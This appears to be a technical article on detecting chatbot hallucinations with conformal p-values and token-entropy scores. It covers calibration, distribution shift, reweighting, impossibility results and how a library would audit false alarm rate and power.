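Suppose an answer has five tokens, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.8 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5 and the highest is 1.8. If 80% of the tokens in good answers have an entropy of at most 0.5, and 97% have at most 1.8, the score is √(0.80 × 0.97), or 0.88. Including the highest value helps when only one token, such as a year, is uncertain, because the mean would hide that uncertainty.

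The score is not a p-value, because F₀ describes single tokens and not whole answers. If tokens are independent, a good answer of 20 tokens has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one token among the most uncertain 5%. Long answers therefore tend to get higher scores even when they are correct. The library's staff can control the false alarm rate by treating the score as a risk score g and ranking it among the scores of acceptable calibration answers.

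Calibration with labels requires a person or a judge model to identify the hallucinated answers. The tester discards these and pools the tokens from the rest to estimate F₀. If the tokens within an answer are independent, 738 good answers give an estimate within 0.05 of the true F₀ everywhere, with 95% confidence, and fewer are needed when answers are longer. The tokens aren't exactly independent, but the typical correlation between neighbouring tokens was only 0.06.

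Without labels, the tester pools the tokens from all answers. This works if hallucinations are rare or if their token entropies are similar to those of good answers. In the experiments the entropies were similar, with a typical gap of 0.10 between the two distributions. Even if half the pooled tokens came from hallucinated answers, the estimate of F₀ would typically shift by about 0.05. When Villani and colleagues contaminated the calibration data to this extent, the median AUROC stayed at 0.653.

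The labels therefore barely improve how well the score ranks answers. Setting the cut-off still requires them, because without labels there is no way to tell how many acceptable answers a given cut-off would flag.

The main experiments covered ten models and eight question sets, with up to 500 answers for each combination. The score's median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity. The researchers also compared 44 versions of the formula on the same data, and theirs ranked best, so the 0.001 advantage could easily come from the choice of formula. The score did about as well overall as several methods that need ten answers per question, which makes it a sensible option for a chatbot that must reply quickly, though an AUROC of 0.65 is low for any detector.

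The paper also proves that the false alarm rate falls exponentially as answers get longer, but the bound is too loose to help with short answers. For a ten-token answer, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a cut-off 0.5 above the normal mean entropy, it guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 96%. In simulations, error rates were about 30% to 40% for answers of around ten tokens and below 0.1% for answers of 1,000. However, the simulations drew each token independently and assumed that every token in a hallucinated answer came from the hallucinated distribution, whereas a real answer of 1,000 tokens may contain one false date among many true statements.

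Tong and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.30 for token entropy. This would mean that hallucinated answers had much lower token entropy than correct ones, the opposite of what Villani and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the sign was reversed. The correct figures would then be 0.70 to 0.83, and token entropy would compare much better with semantic entropy than Tong and colleagues' table suggests.

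### What a rejected null hypothesis means

Neither of these null hypotheses is the same as "S is at most c". The table shows how each can give the wrong impression of whether an answer is true:

| Null hypothesis | Can be false for a true answer if | Can be true for a false answer if |
|---|---|---|
| S is at most c | The reference is wrong or incomplete | The reference contains the same error |
| The prompt's signals look like those of well-answered prompts | The question has several correct answers | The model repeats a misconception |
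| The token entropies look like those of good answers | The answer could be phrased in many ways | The model states a misconception in familiar words |

Rejecting either of the last two hypotheses shows that a case looks unlike the ones the model answered well. It doesn't show that the answer is far from the reference, let alone that it is false. The question about Jane Austen would be unusual in a calibration set of questions with one correct answer each, and the test might flag it for that reason alone.

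The staff can use the signals as evidence about S only if they have labelled cases. Acceptable answers are enough to limit false alarms, but the staff also need hallucinated answers with references to measure the test's power, including some that the chatbot gives every time it is asked the same question. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on token entropies can distinguish hallucinated answers from good ones if both have the same entropies, which may happen when a model has trained on incorrect data.

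## Auditing the test and handling changes in use

The false alarm rate that the library's staff choose holds only while new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. Visitors' questions, facts and chatbots all change, so the staff need to know which changes break the test and which they can correct for. They also need a way to measure the test's actual error rates.

### Four changes that break the test

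A local exhibition may bring questions that the calibration set barely covers. An election can make an old reference answer false. The provider may release a new version of the chatbot, or the staff may rewrite its instructions. If a librarian checks only flagged answers, the newly labelled cases are not a random sample.

| Change | Signs visible without references | What only checked answers reveal |
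|---|---|---|
| New topics | The mix of questions shifts | Whether the error rates differ on the new topics |
| Facts that change | Usually none | Answers that match an old reference but are now false |
| New model version or instructions | Risk scores change on the same questions | Whether the test flags more acceptable answers |
| Feedback on flagged answers only | Every newly labelled case is above the cut-off | How many hallucinations the test misses |

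A rise in the share of flagged answers can come from more false alarms or from more hallucinations. To notice an unannounced model update, the staff could ask the chatbot the same 200 questions every week and compare the risk scores, which requires no reference answers.

Small technical changes can matter a great deal. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models the same and changed only the temperature and the quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory). Eight small models answered multiple-choice questions, and a conformal method gave each question a prediction set meant to contain the right option 90% of the time. Leaving out the right option is the counterpart of a false alarm, because the method rejects a correct answer.

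On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. The average fell to 63.9% when calibration was done under the 11 other combinations of settings, and to 50.8% with the worst combination for each model. The temperature in use was 0.5, the lowest in the study. A low temperature pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a right option that the model ranks second can fall far below a cut-off set at a higher temperature. This probably explains much of the drop. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the drop was smaller, from 91.2% to 82.7%. On a text classification dataset, one model's average under mismatched settings was 94.6%, above the target.

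The library's test could also err in the other direction if the temperature were lowered. Its risk score counts disagreements among repeated replies, and there would be fewer of them, so the test would flag fewer acceptable answers but miss more hallucinations.

If the staff can't know which settings the provider will use, they can calibrate under each plausible combination and flag an answer only when its p-value is low enough under all of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser's version of this method restored coverage in nearly every case, but with larger prediction sets. The library's test would lose power.

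A change of task can do similar damage. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies the opening steps of a model's written reasoning, with a target error rate of 5%. When the method was calibrated on arithmetic problems, its error rate on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K was 14.8%. Transfer in the other direction came close to the target, but without a guarantee. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues studied methods that remove doubtful claims from answers based on retrieved documents. They conclude that the guarantee fails when the data change or distracting material is present, so calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

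Feedback on flagged answers causes a slower problem. Suppose the original calibration set has 1,000 acceptable answers, 50 of them above the cut-off. Over the next few months, the chatbot gives another 1,000 acceptable answers, and the test flags 50 of those. The librarian identifies these 50 as false alarms, and the staff add them to the calibration set. The set now has 1,050 acceptable answers, 100 of them above the old cut-off. To keep the apparent false alarm rate at 5%, the staff raise the cut-off until only about 52 are above it. The real rate falls to about 2.6%, so the test loses power unnecessarily, and each further round of feedback makes this worse.

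Auditors can't detect a loss of power from the flagged cases alone, because those cases include no missed hallucinations. A careless calculation from them would put the test's power at 100%.

### Easy and hard questions

A change in the mix of questions can double the false alarm rate even if the chatbot and the test behave exactly as before. Suppose the test flags 2% of acceptable answers to easy questions and 20% of acceptable answers to hard ones:

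| Acceptable answers | Easy ones flagged | Hard ones flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy, 200 hard | 20 | 40 | 60 of 1,200 (5%) |
| 600 easy, 600 hard | 12 | 120 | 132 of 1,200 (11%) |

If the calibration set had the first mix of questions, the staff were right to claim an average false alarm rate of 5%. But the rate was always higher for hard questions, so the average rises above 5% when school projects bring in more of them.

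A stronger guarantee would limit the false alarm rate to 5% for each kind of question. The staff can get it by calibrating easy and hard questions separately, provided they can tell the two apart without a reference, for example by topic or length. The overall rate then stays at or below 5% however the mix of questions changes. Each group needs at least 19 acceptable calibration answers, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05 and the test can never flag an answer.

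Separate calibration may reduce the test's overall power. Suppose 80% of hallucinations occur on hard questions, and a single cut-off catches 70% of those and 30% of the rest, for an overall power of 62%. Separate cut-offs flag fewer answers to hard questions and more answers to easy ones. If they catch 40% of hallucinations on hard questions and 45% on easy ones, overall power drops to 41%. The staff have to decide whether treating the two kinds of question equally is worth missing the additional hallucinations.

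Groups can also overlap, since a question may be both medical and long. Valentin and colleagues handle this with multicalibration, which adjusts a detector's probabilities to match the observed frequency of hallucinations in each group.

### Why no test can promise a rate for every question

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why we can't keep dividing the groups until each question has its own guarantee. Their example is a doctor who gives each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

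They restate an earlier result about methods that make no assumptions about the data. If such a method covers the true value with probability 1 − α at almost every point, its intervals have infinite average length at almost every point that isn't an atom. An atom is an exact value with a positive probability of occurring, so it can recur.

Their own theorem concerns a weaker promise, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. It applies to methods that keep this promise for all distributions, at a finite sample size, with independent cases from one distribution. For any distribution of the inputs without atoms, the average interval length is at least

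the minimum over c′ from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α) / (1 − c′α)] × L(1 − c′αδ)

Here L(1 − a) is the shortest average length that achieves coverage of 1 − a when the distribution is known. With c′ = 1, the expression is L(1 − αδ), which is the length of a 99.5% interval if α is 5% and δ is 10%. Smaller values of c′ correspond to methods that sometimes return an empty interval at random.

The library could keep the promise crudely by limiting its overall false alarm rate to 0.5%. Even if every false alarm fell on one group with a tenth of the acceptable answers, that group's rate would be only 5%. The theorem shows that, for prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better than this.

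The same reasoning applies to a test with a guaranteed 5% false alarm rate for every question. If the calibration set doesn't contain the new question, the data can't rule out that the chatbot's answers to it are acceptable despite their high risk scores. To keep the guarantee in that case, the test can flag the question at most 5% of the time. The same limit then applies when the answer is hallucinated, so the test's power is also at most 5%.

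Useful guarantees are still possible for questions that visitors ask repeatedly, because these are atoms of the question distribution. The staff could calibrate separately for a question that comes up hundreds of times. Assumptions about the data also help in principle, but the coverage theorem for Generative Score Inference shows that a bound based on them may guarantee little in practice. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, including a method that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

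For most libraries, a short list of groups fixed in advance is the practical choice. Barber and colleagues prove that this works even when groups overlap. Their method calculates a cut-off for each group and applies to each case the most cautious cut-off among its groups. The intervals stay reasonably short if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of calibration cases.

### Reweighting when the questions change

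Covariate shift is a change in the mix of questions that leaves the relation between a question and its outcome unchanged. The easy and hard questions are an example. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct conformal prediction for it, by giving each calibration case a weight:

w = how common this kind of question is in use / how common it is in the calibration set

For the library's test, the corrected p-value is

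(w of the new case + total w of acceptable calibration answers at least as risky) / (w of the new case + total w of all acceptable calibration answers)

In the example, answers to easy questions make up five sixths of the acceptable calibration answers but half of those in use, so they get a weight of 0.6 and answers to hard questions get a weight of 3. The old cut-off flags 20 easy and 40 hard calibration answers, with a total weight of 132 out of 1,200, so the correct false alarm rate for the new mix is 11%. If the staff raise the cut-off until it flags only 5 easy and 18 hard answers, the weighted total falls to 57 and the false alarm rate to just under 5%. The rate on hard questions is still 9%, because reweighting corrects only the average.

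Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 1,200² / 2,160, or about 667, so the 1,200 weighted answers are about as informative as 667 equally weighted ones.

For real questions, the weights have to be estimated. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) do this by turning each question into an embedding of 384 numbers and training a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. A calibration question gets a high weight if the classifier rates it as likely to be new. If the two sets differ greatly, the new case can outweigh all the others. Its p-value would then be close to 1, and the test would flag nothing. To prevent this, the method replaces the new case's weight with the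 largest weight in the calibration set.

Ordinary and reweighted conformal prediction were compared on 16 open models, calibrating on one exam subject and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The coverage target was 90%. With the ordinary version, several models had coverage below the target on more than half the pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets somewhat larger, but coverage on some pairs was still below 90%.

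Lin and colleagues argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage improved most where it had been worst. This is only partial evidence, since coverage that is already near 100% has little room to rise under any method. The questions were also multiple-choice, and the researchers note that open-ended answers would need new scores and new evaluation methods.

The evidence for hallucination detection is more modest. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* compares a correction with the standard method when the mix of question types varies. Both caught roughly the intended share of hallucinations on average, but the standard method's results varied more between mixes.

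Guarantees are hard to obtain when the weights must be estimated. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants to answer at least a chosen share of new questions automatically and keep the error rate among those answers below a limit. Their method either certifies that both requirements will be met or refuses. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified 583 when it had the exact weights and only 8 when it had to estimate them. Both requirements held in every setting it certified. When they calibrated the method on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions and then applied it to questions about news articles, it refused, which is more useful to a hospital than an unsupported error rate.

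### When reweighting can't help

Reweighting fails when the relation between question and score changes. Suppose an update makes the chatbot's wording vary more, so that the test now flags 6% of acceptable answers to easy questions and 30% of those to hard ones. With the original mix of five easy questions to each hard one, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. Because the mix of questions hasn't changed, every weight is 1 and reweighting doesn't correct the increase.

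Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, observed this with models that answered multiple-choice questions. Calibrating on answers the models gave alone produced 90% coverage. When the models first read messages in which other participants all supported the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. Reweighting by question did not change the result. Recalibrating on answers given after reading such messages restored 90% coverage, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

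If the chatbot's instructions change and no calibration case has the new ones, the staff need new answers to their old questions, as after any model update. The instructions, like the surrounding messages, can be treated as part of the question, which makes the change a covariate shift, but reweighting can't correct for it without cases that have the new instructions.

When the facts change and a reference becomes outdated, the staff have to correct it and recalculate S, even if the chatbot's answer is the same.

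### What labelled errors make possible

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether detection is possible at all. Their framework has a countable list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. One of these sets, K, contains the statements true in the real world. G is the set of all statements the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

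A detector receives true statements one at a time and would eventually receive every member of K. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds. After each step, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards, for every possible K, G and order of examples.

Their first theorem covers detectors that see only correct examples. Detection is possible exactly when a learner with the same examples could eventually identify K. Dana Angluin's 1980 work implies that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds.

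For instance, suppose every whole number is a true statement in one world, while in each other world only numbers up to some limit are true. A model that can produce every number hallucinates in all the worlds with a limit. But no finite number of true examples can show whether a limit exists.

The paper's illustration is mistaken. The paper states that no detector works when the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest number in each world identifies it, so a learner that always guesses the smallest number seen so far will eventually be right. By the paper's theorem, detection is therefore possible. The error doesn't affect the theorem's proof.

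In the second theorem, the detector also receives labelled errors. If it eventually sees every possible statement with a correct true-or-false label, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce.

These results have limited bearing on the library's test, for three reasons. First, the verdict is about everything the model could produce. The staff already know that their chatbot sometimes hallucinates, and they want to know whether a particular answer is a hallucination. Second, the detector succeeds only in the limit, with no sample size known to be enough and no signal that its verdict is final. Third, the theorems involve no error rates. A class-conditional p-value can limit false alarms using only acceptable answers. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because the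 p-value doesn't guarantee power.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications, such as perfect labels and unlimited computing time, make the task easier, so a negative result should carry over to practice. But they also require the detector to be right in every possible world, whereas a statistical test is allowed to be wrong at a known rate.

The second theorem is no more directly useful, because its detector recognises only errors that someone has already labelled. It is consistent with the staff's need for labelled errors to measure power, but the paper leaves open how many they need and what happens when some labels are wrong.

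### Accurate probabilities that separate answers poorly

Some teams check whether a detector's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, about 30% of the answers it rates at 30% should be hallucinated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates across bins of predictions, so 0 is perfect.

Accurate probabilities don't guarantee that the detector can tell good answers from bad ones. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested detectors on 600 answers, from four small open models and 50 questions in each of three subject areas:

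| Detector | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| The model's own rating | 0.390 | 0.688 |

Semantic entropy gave by far the most accurate probabilities, but it ranked answers hardly better than guessing. The model's own rating ranked answers best, though its probabilities were much less accurate.

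In the extreme case, a detector gives every answer the same probability and therefore cannot single out any answer to flag. About 56.5% of the 600 answers were hallucinated, so a detector that always outputs 0.565 would have a calibration error of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

The result for semantic entropy is less solid than it looks in the table. Its raw scores were higher for correct answers than for hallucinated ones, so Cherif reversed them after seeing the labels. Reversing the scores changes their calibration, since a score of 0.9 becomes 0.1, although the paper states that it has no effect. With 600 answers, an AUROC of 0.527 is also within chance variation of 0.5.

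Pooling the three areas can also make a detector look better than it is, because their hallucination rates differ widely. The rate was 93% on questions about common misconceptions, 74% on questions from web searches and 2.5% on school science. A detector that scored each answer only by its area's rate would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91, far above any real detector in the study, even though it couldn't separate two answers from the same area. Auditors should therefore calculate AUROC within each area.

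Cut-offs also worked badly when moved from one area to another. Cherif measured this with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. Cut-offs from the two areas with many hallucinations scored 0.82 to 0.85 on those areas but 0.06 on school science. Even the high scores are unimpressive, because flagging every answer would have scored 0.85 on the web questions and 0.96 on the misconceptions.

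The library's conformal p-values can be useful even if the underlying probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they separate hallucinated answers from correct ones well. If the staff instead flag answers above a fixed probability, or show visitors each answer's probability, the probabilities must also be accurate.

### How to run an audit

An audit should estimate the false alarm rate and the power from answers the chatbot gave in normal use. The staff choose flagged and unflagged answers at random, and the people who check them shouldn't see the flags or risk scores. For each question, the checkers first write a reference answer without seeing the chatbot's, so that the staff can calculate S. They then check the chatbot's claims against current sources.

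Having both S and a verdict on truth for each answer helps the staff locate a fault. If the false alarm rate is on target among answers with S at most c but too high among true answers, the fault lies in the score, the threshold or the references, and recalibrating won't help. If the rate is too high even among answers with S at most c, the calibration set no longer matches the answers in use.

An audit needs at least 59 acceptable answers to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, and 59 are enough only if the test flags none of them. The calculation is the same as for FactTest's calibration set. A guarantee for each kind of question needs at least 59 acceptable answers to questions of that kind.

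A good test will often fail an audit that small. If the true false alarm rate is 2%, 59 acceptable answers will produce no false alarms only about 30% of the time. An audit of 181 acceptable answers can allow up to four false alarms with the same confidence, and a test with a 2% rate would pass it about 70% of the time.

Sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately gives more information for the same work. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month and the test flags 800. The staff check 200 flagged and 400 unflagged answers, with these results for truth:

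| | Checked | True | False | Estimated true in the month | Estimated false in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 80 | 120 | 320 | 480 |
| Unflagged | 400 | 388 | 12 | 8,924 | 276 |

Each checked answer represents 4 answers if it was flagged and 23 if it wasn't. The estimated false alarm rate is 320 out of 9,244, or 3.5%, and the estimated power is 480 out of 756, or 63%. Without this scaling, the 600 checked answers would give a false alarm rate of 17% and a power of 91%, both far too high.

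The staff should report intervals as well. The exact 95% interval is about 33% to 47% for the share of flagged answers that are true, and about 1.6% to 5.2% for the share of unflagged answers that are false. Combining the extremes of these intervals gives a false alarm rate between 2.9% and 4.1% and power between 47% and 79%, with at least 90% confidence that both ranges hold. Power is much less certain because its estimate depends on only 12 missed hallucinations. Checking more unflagged answers would do the most to narrow its interval.

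Every audit report should include the test's power, since a test that flags nothing has no false alarms. Chen and colleagues point out a similar flaw in the usual measure of factuality, which counts an empty answer as correct, so they also measure how often a filtered answer contains anything.

The staff should write down a rule for recalibrating before they see any results. A reasonable one is:

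1. Recalibrate before use after any known change to the model, its instructions, its temperature or the way the staff calculate S.
2. Audit every month, and recalibrate if the whole interval for the false alarm rate, measured with S, is above 5%.
3. Investigate the risk score if the whole interval for power is below a chosen minimum, such as 50%. Recalibrating alone can't make a weak score separate answers better.
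4. Check more answers if an interval is too wide to support a decision.

With intervals like those above, a test whose true rate is 5% has at most a 5% chance of triggering an unnecessary recalibration in any one month. Over 12 independent audits, the chance of at least one unnecessary recalibration could reach 46%. If this creates too much work, staff can use wider intervals or confirm the result with a second sample.

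The audited answers can also serve as new calibration cases. Giving flagged answers a weight of 4 and unflagged answers a weight of 23 corrects for having checked a larger share of the flagged ones. These weights are known exactly, unlike weights from a classifier. Once the audited answers are used for calibration, the next audit needs a fresh sample.
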